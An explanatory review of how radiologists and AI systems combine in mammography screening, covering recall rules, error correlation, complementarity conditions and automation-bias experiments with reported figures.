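$$s_{\text{either}} = 1 - (m_R m_A + \mathrm{cov}), \qquad s_{\text{both}} = s_R s_A + \mathrm{cov}.$$

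The same covariance lowers one and raises the other. Overlapping misses mean overlapping finds, and the both rule depends on those.

Suppose the reader has a specificity of 97% and the AI 95%. Among the 9,930 women without cancer, the reader wrongly flags 298 and the AI 497. If these errors are unrelated, both flag the same 15 women. Recalling every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI therefore produces 780 false alarms, while recalling only those flagged by both produces 15.

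The third rule is arbitration whenever the reader and the AI disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse this arrangement with a second human as the tiebreaker. If the arbitrator has sensitivity $s_T$ on disputed cancers, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is

$$s_{\text{arb}} = s_{\text{both}} + s_T\,(s_{\text{either}} - s_{\text{both}}).$$

The term in brackets is the share of cancers in dispute. The table gives results for two arbitrators. One performs on disputed examinations as the first reader does on all examinations, and the other performs like arbitrators in the Danish programme.

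| Who decides on recall | Cancers found: unrelated misses | Cancers found: correlation 0.4 | Cancers found: complete overlap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 298 |
| AI alone | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 497 |
| Either flags | 66.5 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 780 |
| Both flag | 42.0 | 46.8 | 52.5 | 15 |
| Arbitration, arbitrator like first reader | 60.4 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 38 |
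| Arbitration at Danish rates | 64.3 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 378 |

Compared with the reader alone, the either rule adds 482 false alarms. If the reader's and algorithm's misses are unrelated, it also finds 14 more cancers, which works out to 34 added false alarms per additional cancer. That ratio rises to 53 at a correlation of 0.4 and to 138 if the misses overlap completely. The both rule removes nearly all false alarms, but at a correlation of 0.4 it finds 5.7 fewer cancers than the reader alone.

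The false-alarm column assumes that the reader and the AI wrongly flag healthy women independently of each other. If these errors have a correlation of 0.1, the either rule produces 743 false alarms instead of 780, because more of them fall on the same women, and the both rule produces 52 instead of 15. Correlated errors among healthy women therefore help the either rule, while correlated errors among women with cancer hurt it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) states this as a general result for any two tests, and the reverse for the both rule.

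A more complex rule can't get much more out of two yes-or-no answers. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) explain in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that if both tests do better than guessing, the only efficient choices are to call a case positive when either test is positive, to call it positive only when both are, or to use one test alone. With any other rule, sensitivity or specificity could be improved without lowering the other. This limit doesn't apply to arbitration, because the arbitrator looks at the images again and adds new information.

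The first arbitrator in the table finds more cancers than either party alone, with only 38 false alarms. This result may be too optimistic because it depends on the arbitrator treating disputed examinations like any others. Disputed examinations are harder than average, and the arbitrator knows that someone has already found them suspicious.

The Danish figures come from *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. Arbitrators could see both readers' decisions, and radiologists with at least ten years' experience did most of the arbitrations. Arbitrators recalled about half of the women whose readers had disagreed, with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 52.5%. Double reading with this arbitration had a sensitivity of 74.0%, compared with 63.5% for first readers alone, and its specificity was no worse.

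At these rates and a correlation of 0.4, arbitration in the example halves the false alarms and misses only 1.3 of the cancers that the either rule finds. This estimate is more believable, though the Danish disputes were between two radiologists, and arbitrators might treat an AI's flag differently. Even a perfect arbitrator could not recover the 8.3 cancers that neither the reader nor the AI flagged, because those examinations never reach arbitration.

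### Letting the threshold vary

The table applies to one threshold each for the radiologist and the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues kept the AI's threshold fixed and worked out what happens as the radiologist's varies.

They studied two forms of triage. In rule-out, the AI clears every examination below its threshold, so a patient is recalled only if both the AI and the radiologist flag the examination, as under the both rule. In rule-in, the AI recalls everyone above a threshold and the radiologist decides on the others, as under the either rule. For each form, they derived a curve of true-positive against false-positive rates. They modeled the dependence between the AI's and the radiologist's scores with copulas, functions that join two separate distributions into a joint one.

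For several families of copulas, the area under the rule-out curve provably grows when the reader's and the AI's scores are more strongly correlated among women with cancer and less strongly correlated among women without it. For rule-in, the effects are reversed. The area covers only part of the usual range of false-positive rates because, with the AI threshold fixed, the reader cannot recall a woman the AI has cleared in rule-out, or clear a woman it has recalled in rule-in.

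In theory, combining a weaker AI with a stronger radiologist can improve on the radiologist alone. One example in the paper is a dataset from Emory University in Atlanta, with 119 mammogram images with cancer and 271 without. The AI, a runner-up in a public competition, had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.847 for the radiologists. The correlation between their scores was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for the rest.

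At one threshold, the AI had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 50%. Clearing every image that scored below that threshold would have lowered the radiologists' sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7% and raised their specificity from 76.8% to 88.2%. If the radiologists and the AI had flagged cancers independently, sensitivity would have fallen further, to 64.9% (0.763 × 0.85). In all three of the paper's datasets, models that included the measured correlation predicted joint performance better than models that assumed independence.

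A radiologist working alone can raise specificity at the expense of sensitivity by recalling fewer women, so the same trade by a radiologist and AI together is not by itself an improvement. The two have to be compared at the same false-positive rate. Because the AI has removed many false alarms, the radiologist can recall more readily among the remaining images. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated that the pair would then have higher sensitivity than the radiologist alone at false-positive rates between roughly 0 and 15%.

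That range includes the rates of real screening programmes, but the evidence for the gain is indirect. The radiologists' measured false-positive rate on these images was 23%, which is outside the range. The researchers had only this one average operating point, and drew the rest of the radiologists' curve by assuming it had the same general shape as the AI's. No radiologist read the images knowing that an AI had already removed some. The example therefore shows that a weaker AI can help, but gives no reliable estimate of how much.

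In the Stockholm data, the gain from combining the radiologist and the AI depended on the AI's threshold. The AI had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the radiologist. When the AI cleared 80% of the women without cancer, the pair did better than either alone at false-positive rates from 3% to 20%. When it cleared only 40% or 20% of them, the pair still did better than the radiologist but generally worse than the AI alone.

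### When a weaker AI adds more than a stronger one

An AI's potential benefit to a reader depends on its sensitivity for the cancers that the reader misses. In the example, the AI finds 80% of all cancers in every scenario. Of the 17.5 cancers the reader misses, it finds 80% if the reader's and AI's misses are unrelated, 52% if their correlation is 0.4, and 20% if they overlap completely.

An AI that finds only 60% of all cancers can therefore be the better partner. If its misses are unrelated to the reader's, 7 cancers escape both, compared with 8.3 for the AI that finds 80% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the reader's. An AI that finds 85% would do worse than either if the reader also missed every cancer it missed, because 10.5 would then escape both. This comparison assumes that all three AIs raise the same number of false alarms. If the weakest AI had to flag far more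 women to find the cancers the reader misses, it would be a poor choice.

A reader can also add little when the AI is strong. Mastrianni and colleagues' third dataset came from a Dutch enriched reader study of 150 women, half of them with cancer. They paired the AI with one of the study's 12 radiologists, whose performance was about the median. Rule-out, rule-in and a combination of the two all performed better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone.

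Berger and colleagues found the same pattern outside mammography when they applied their arbitration rule to six existing collections of human and AI decisions. Two were on skin cancer and the others on deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The rule was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but the AI alone was more accurate than the rule in all six collections.

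According to a mathematical analysis, arbitration can beat both the AI and the human majority only if the AI's decisions are not strongly correlated with the humans' and, usually, the AI is only slightly more accurate than they are. If the AI is much better, a human tiebreaker overturns too many of its correct answers. Overall accuracy is a crude measure for screening, though, because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A programme that cares more about avoiding one of these errors could reasonably choose a combination that is less accurate overall.

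## When a reader who sees the AI's answer does better than either alone

With concurrent support, the reader decides case by case whether to keep their own opinion or accept the AI's, with no fixed rule for combining the two. Even a reader and an AI whose errors barely overlap can do badly together if the reader defers to the AI in the wrong cases.

### Eight patterns of right and wrong

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes each case by whether the reader was right before seeing the AI's answer, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each occurred in two of the seven medical studies the paper reanalysed. In one, radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans. In the other, endoscopists judged from video clips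 whether growths in the bowel were adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

| Reader, AI, final | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Reader and AI right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Reader rightly overrides the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Reader wrongly gives way to the AI | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Reader rightly gives way to the AI | 46 | 827 |
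| 010 | Reader wrongly overrides the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Reader and AI wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Everyone wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Pattern 100 is what automation bias looks like in such data, and pattern 010 is under-reliance.

### The conditions for beating both

Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. It assumes Agreement, meaning that when the reader and the AI give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision. This rules out patterns 110 and 001, in which the final decision differs from the shared answer. The rest of the argument consists of counting cases.

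When the reader and the AI agree, the team gives the same answer, so the three scores can differ only because of cases where the reader and the AI disagree. Each time the reader overrides the AI, the team gains a case on the AI if the override is right and loses one if it is wrong. The team therefore scores higher than the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, a condition Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction.

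The team beats the unaided reader exactly when, among the disagreements in which the reader gave way to the AI, giving way was right more often than wrong. This condition is called Algorithmic Correction. Under Agreement, complementarity therefore holds if and only if both conditions are met.

Real readers sometimes change an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Writing $p_{101}$ for the share of cases with pattern 101, and so on, the differences in accuracy are then

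$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = (p_{101} - p_{010}) + (p_{001} - p_{110})$$

$$\text{team} - \text{reader} = (p_{011} - p_{100}) + (p_{001} - p_{110}).$$

The paper's most general result, Theorem 4, amounts to requiring that both differences be positive. If the AI is more accurate than the reader, it is enough for the first difference to be positive, because a team that is more accurate than the AI is then also more accurate than the reader.

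These results hold for any set of decisions, however the readers reached them, so they cannot predict whether a new team will succeed. They are useful for explaining why a team failed, because they separate two kinds of failure that a single accuracy figure would combine.

### Knee scans and bowel lesions

In the knee study, the radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times, so Human Correction failed and the team fell 36 readings behind the AI. In rare cases, a radiologist departed from an answer they had shared with the AI, which put the team another 10 readings behind. The team was right in 1,196 of 1,548 readings (0.77), compared with 1,242 for the AI alone (0.80).

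Algorithmic Correction held, since the radiologists correctly deferred to the AI 46 times and wrongly deferred 21 times. Subtracting the same 10 cases leaves them 15 above their unaided score of 1,181 (0.76). The AI helped them, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same study, found instead that radiologists with AI support beat both the AI and their own unaided reading. When radiologists gave their own answer first, their final accuracy was 84% to 85%, depending on expertise, if they saw only the AI's answer. It was 73% to 80% if they also saw a heat map of the image regions behind that answer. These figures average about 81%, not the 77% in the later reanalysis. The differences between individual ways of presenting the AI were not statistically significant. The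 counts show how a team can be less accurate than its AI, but they are weak evidence that knee radiologists working with AI generally are.

In colorectal endoscopy, both conditions held. The endoscopists were right to override the AI 954 times and wrong to do so 251 times. They were right to defer to it 827 times and wrong to do so 540 times. The team's accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone.

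The endoscopists could tell, to some extent, when the AI was reliable. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked them how confident the AI seemed about each lesion (*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*). The AI was right 91% of the time when it seemed very confident and 67% of the time when it seemed very unsure. When the endoscopists disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. The software did not explain its answers. The endoscopists apparently judged its confidence from how consistently it gave the same diagnosis as the video played, and from how often it gave none.

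The AI's score of 0.73 is strict, though, because it counts as errors the 1,498 readings in which the endoscopist took the AI's output as uncertain or did not notice it. Without those readings, the AI's accuracy was 85%. If each of them had instead been given a 50% chance of being correct, the AI would have scored about 0.80, the same as the team. An AI that gives uncertain outputs on hard lesions may well be useful to an endoscopist, but whether this team did better than the AI alone depends on how those readings are scored.

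The endoscopists gave their unaided answers at least two weeks before their aided ones, so some changes that look like responses to the AI may be ordinary inconsistency. That would also explain most of the 418 cases in which the endoscopist and the AI had given the same answer but the endoscopist's final decision was different.

### The dominance trap

The table below gives the same accounts for all seven studies.

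| Task | AI | Reader alone | AI alone | Team | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding potential, endoscopy | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | Simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
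| Ulcerative colitis activity, endoscopy | Simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | Real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | Real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |

Readers did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies. But readers using the AI outperformed the AI alone only in the three studies where unaided readers were already more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a clearly better AI discourages people from correcting it, so its errors go uncorrected.

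The counts from those four studies suggest instead that under-reliance on the AI was a bigger problem than excessive deference to it. Readers whose first answer was right kept it 85% to 91% of the time after seeing a wrong answer from the AI. But readers whose first answer was wrong also kept it 59% to 84% of the time when the AI was right.

A more accurate AI is also harder to beat because the reader has to be better at judging when to override it. In the knee study, the reader and the AI disagreed 507 times, and the AI was right in 284 of these cases. A radiologist who overrode the AI in a random share of them would have been wrong more often than right. To match the AI's accuracy, the radiologists had to keep their right answers at about 1.27 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones, but they kept them at only 1.08 times that rate.

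Five of the seven AIs were simulated: researchers supplied the answers and could choose how often they were wrong. These errors may not resemble those of real software. In the knee study, the correlation between the radiologists' errors and the AI's was only 0.04, calculated from the counts. It was 0.36 for the real colorectal system and about 0.5 for misses in the Dutch mammograms. Less overlap in errors raises the accuracy a team could reach, but doesn't help the team reach it. The reader or the AI was right in 95% of the knee readings, so the team could have improved much more than a mammography team could, but it achieved hardly any of that improvement.

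None of the seven tasks required readers to search screening images for cancer. The colorectal study came closest, but its software had already drawn a box around each lesion, so the endoscopists only had to classify it. On a mammogram, an AI mark can also point to a spot the reader skipped.

### A break-even rule for missed cancers

For sensitivity alone, a simpler rule considers only the cancers. Suppose the AI misses a share $q$ of them. Among the cancers it finds, support raises the reader's sensitivity by $g$, because the marks point out lesions that the reader would have missed. Among the cancers it misses, support lowers the reader's sensitivity by $l$, because the absence of a mark is reassuring. The overall change in sensitivity is

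$$\Delta = (1-q)\,g - q\,l,$$

which is positive only when

$$q < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

AI support can raise readers' detection rate for cancers the AI finds and lower it for cancers the AI misses. If the two changes are equal in percentage points, readers detect more cancers overall as long as the AI finds more than half of them. If the drop is three times the rise, the AI must find more than three quarters.

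In the earlier example of 70 cancers, the reader finds 52.5, the AI finds 56, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. The AI finds 9.2 cancers that the reader misses, and the reader finds 5.7 that the AI misses. Suppose that, with support, the reader picks up half of the 9.2 but loses a third of the 5.7. Then $g$ is 8.2 percentage points (4.6 of 56 cancers) and $l$ is 13.6 points (1.9 of 14), so the break-even miss rate is 38%. The AI misses only 20%, so support helps, raising the reader's total from 52.5 to 55.2 cancers.

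The AI alone would still have found 56 cancers. A reader using the AI finds more than that only if they catch more cancers that the AI missed than they dismiss cancers that it found. This is Human Correction again, restricted to cancers. In the example, the reader catches 3.8 cancers that the AI missed and dismisses 4.6 that it found, so together they find 0.8 fewer than the AI alone.

The same calculation works for all the cases in Campagner and colleagues' data, counting errors instead of missed cancers. The knee AI was wrong in 20% of readings, below the break-even rate of 30%, and the colorectal AI was wrong in 27%, below its break-even rate of 45%. Both therefore improved on the unaided readers, and the colorectal AI was further below its break-even rate.

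An experiment that plants many AI errors can produce misleading results about the clinic, because it fixes $q$ in advance. With the gain and loss from the example, an AI that missed half of the cancers would lower the reader's sensitivity by 2.7 points, while one that missed a fifth would raise it by 3.8 points. If researchers report $g$ and $l$ separately, a screening programme can use its own value of $q$ to estimate the effect. The estimate is only approximate, since frequent errors may also change $g$ and $l$.

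All three quantities must also refer to the same cancers. In AIMS, Google's system missed 45.9% of cancers when later ones were counted. That is above the 38% break-even in the example, but it does not show that support would do harm, because readers without the AI had also missed most of those later cancers, and support cannot cause them to miss a cancer they would have missed anyway.

The rule does not account for false alarms, so support that only makes readers recall more women would pass it. A programme therefore needs the same kind of analysis for women without cancer, with the AI's false flags in place of its misses.

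### Two tests in the wider evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

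The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

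Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People's reluctance to change their minds could also produce much of this pattern. They made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, and if they tend to keep their own answers, the result stays close to their own performance. Keeping their answers does little harm when they are better than the AI, but a lot when the AI is better. Campagner and colleagues' counts fit this second explanation, but both could be true.

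The average loss is not a reliable forecast for mammography, because results varied widely between experiments and the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. The average was negative (−0.27) for decisions between fixed options, which include screening, and positive but not significantly so (0.19) for creative work.

Newer software has not removed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The agents could have misread some studies, and the human checks on their work were small. The analysis excluded simple classifiers, so it shows that the pattern extends beyond older kinds of AI, but not how large the gap would be in screening.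 Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also had a figure for the AI alone, so most experiments could not have detected a team that did worse than its software.

The right comparison for a radiologist using AI depends on the alternatives available to the screening programme. If the law or public trust requires a radiologist to make every decision, AI alone is not an option, and beating the unaided radiologist is a real benefit. A programme that could let the AI decide some cases by itself also needs to know whether adding the radiologist improves on the AI. European programmes also need a comparison with two readers and arbitration, because a single reader with AI may do better than either alone and still find fewer cancers than two readers with arbitration.

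### When support fails even the easier test

An AI can be more accurate than most readers and still not improve their work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability estimates. Judged against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, the estimates were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates when they saw them, but their assessments did not improve on average. They improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

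To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. Let $p$ be the probability of disease $D$ that a radiologist reports, $s_A$ the AI's output and $s_H$ what the radiologist knows from the case itself. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{\Pr(s_A\mid D)}{\Pr(s_A\mid \text{no }D)} + d\,\log\frac{\Pr(D\mid s_H)}{\Pr(\text{no }D\mid s_H)}.$$

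An ideal reader gives both terms a weight of 1 and includes in the AI term only the information that the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading ($b<d$) and treated its output as independent of that reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

A reader whose only mistake is giving the AI's answer too little weight still gains something from it, so that mistake alone cannot explain the harm. But a reader who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can do worse than they did without it. If a harmless shadow looks suspicious to both, the radiologist counts the same evidence twice and becomes too sure of disease. Correlated errors leave the AI fewer misses to catch, and they also give false confidence to readers who take agreement as confirmation.

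Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases are best handled by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist who sees the estimate.

Practice with feedback might help readers do better with AI than either does alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants saw AI explanations without such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty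 range included zero. No experiment directly compared participants who got feedback with those who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Screening also gives readers little feedback on the AI marks they dismiss, since only follow-up can show whether those marks were right.

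## What readers do when the AI misses a cancer or gives a wrong category

The break-even rule needs a figure for how much harm AI support does when the AI is wrong. Ordinary screening rarely provides one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that trials in real clinics have the same problem, because nobody can count the missed cancers at the time. Experimenters therefore either pick old cases that a real AI system got wrong or make up wrong answers and present them as the AI's.

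In experiments on the older software, readers missed fewer cancers when the software correctly highlighted them, according to *The message matters*. But when it left a cancer unmarked, or highlighted some other area, they missed more than they would have without it. Wrong prompts also led them to recall more healthy women. Current systems are right more often, so they should cause this kind of harm less often, but readers may also check them less carefully.

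### Wrong categories from a pretend AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 categories were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

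| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggested category was correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, were the most accurate but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups.

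The drop of 60 percentage points in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly, for example, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

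A wrong category does not always change the woman's care. A radiologist who accepts a 5 instead of a 4 still recalls her, but one who accepts a 2 instead of a 4 does not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the advice given to the radiologists did not come from a working product.

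A later experiment added a reading without AI and made the errors subtler. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI and then, at least a month later, with a system's suggested categories. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions uncomfortably often. The experiment is weak evidence on whether experience protects against this, because it included only two radiologists at each level of experience.

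### Cancers that a real system left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real errors made by Lunit's commercial software. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with AI marks on every region that the software scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

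For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader found 10 of them without the AI but only five or six with it. For the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of them without the AI and five or six with it.

The fall in sensitivity is unlikely to be a quirk of a few readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper in *Radiology*, gives its P value as 0.002. With ten readers, that is the smallest value the exact form of the researchers' test can produce, and it occurs only if all ten changed in the same direction. But because the test compares readers rather than cancers, it doesn't show that the loss would be similar for a different set of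 14 cancers. The study also used only one vendor's software, and the readers had little experience of working with AI.

The order of the rounds is a more serious weakness. Everyone read without AI first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks. Memory probably doesn't explain the fall in sensitivity, since readers who remembered a cancer would have found it again. It is harder to rule out that readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round. In the first round, the typical reader had recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the AI flagged, so a stricter threshold for recall would have raised specificity as well as lowered sensitivity, whatever the AI displayed. The researchers could have separated this effect from the AI's by having half of the readers start with the AI.

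Taib and colleagues conclude that readers may dismiss false marks, which would explain the rise in specificity, but readers may instead have been reassured by low AI scores. In one example that AuntMinnie reproduces, six of ten readers wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram for recall without AI. With the AI, which scored three regions 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two did. A reader who was already worried about a region could have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. The software displayed any region that scored 10 or more, so many of its marks may have had low scores. If so, readers followed the AI on the healthy women as well as on the missed cancers, becoming less suspicious when it indicated low suspicion.

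### Small changes in gaze

Eye-tracking cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed when they read with the AI, and 0.47 when they read without it.

Average fixation time also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which mammograms this applies to. AuntMinnie and an AuntMinnieEurope opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attribute the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. The researchers' abstract attributes them to the AI's false positives. The paper itself does too, judging by a passage in Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks. The shorter fixations almost certainly belong to the false positives,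 because the researchers' own words are the better evidence.

Hall reports that Taib and colleagues believe readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area and therefore overlooked lesions. The gaze data only weakly support this, because fixations became about 6% less frequent while sensitivity fell by nearly half. The data are also averaged over a whole examination, so they cannot show whether a reader's eyes reached the tumour. Readers may have looked at the cancer just as long as before and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, which would be a decision error in the scheme of Kundel and colleagues.

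The gaze data offer some evidence against a general change between rounds, because readers' fixations did not change on the examinations that the AI got right. This evidence is also limited, because a reader can adopt a stricter threshold for recall without looking at the images differently.

Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set thresholds that minimize missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, because median reading time was 34 seconds for examinations with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none. For any given system, the two recommendations conflict because a lower threshold also adds marks, so only a more accurate system could satisfy both.

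### Showing the marks at once or on request

Gommers and three colleagues had nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, with at least 18 days between sessions. To avoid the problem of a fixed order, they randomised the order of the three conditions for each radiologist. Half of the women had cancer. The software was a recent version of Transpara, which scores regions from 1 to 100 and marks those that score 43 or more.

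In one condition the radiologists had no AI. With full concurrent support, they saw an overall category (low, intermediate or elevated) and any marks with their scores as soon as they opened an examination. With on-request support, they saw the category immediately but had to click a button to see the marks.

The researchers counted the AI as wrong if it scored a cancer below 43 or a healthy woman at 43 or above, and they deliberately included many of these errors. The AI was right on 102 examinations and wrong on 48. The numbers of women in the lower four rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

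| Measure | No AI | On request | Full concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all examinations (150) | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| AUC, AI right (102) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AUC, AI wrong (48) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI found (66) | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI missed (9) | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Specificity, healthy women the AI cleared (36) | 88.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
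| Specificity, healthy women the AI flagged (39) | 60.1% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

The AUCs for the two groups are extreme because of how the researchers divided the examinations. The AI's own AUC was 1 in the group it got right, because it scored every cancer higher than every healthy woman, and 0 in the group it got wrong, because it scored every cancer lower. AI support moved the radiologists towards the AI in both groups, and the changes were statistically significant.

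The radiologists' AUC on the second group was already below 0.5 without AI. Like the AI, they rated the healthy women in that group as more suspicious than the women with cancer, which is another sign that the same cases are hard for both. The AI's errors made the radiologists' poor performance worse.

Delaying the marks made almost no difference to AUC in either group. Gommers concludes that radiologists are prone to automation bias regardless of when the marks appear. But the experiment was a weak test of timing, because even the on-request version displayed the AI's category from the start. If the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologist saw the category "low" in both conditions, and pressing the button revealed no marks. Gommers notes that the experiment did not test hiding the category as well, which would let radiologists form an opinion before seeing any of the AI's output.

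All nine radiologists said they would rather read with AI. Seven wanted to see the marks only on request, and three of those would have preferred to hide the category too. Reading took an average of 35 seconds per examination with either form of support and 32 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Following a false alarm

The evidence that AI errors make readers miss cancers is more consistent than the evidence that they make readers raise false alarms. Among healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers' specificity fell by only about three points in Gommers's experiment, which was not statistically significant, and rose in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. This may be because a false mark directs readers to a particular spot, where they can see that the tissue looks harmless, while a cancer the AI misses has no mark to prompt a closer look.

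Less experienced readers may find false marks harder to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI gave categories that were too high, though both experiments included only a few very experienced readers.

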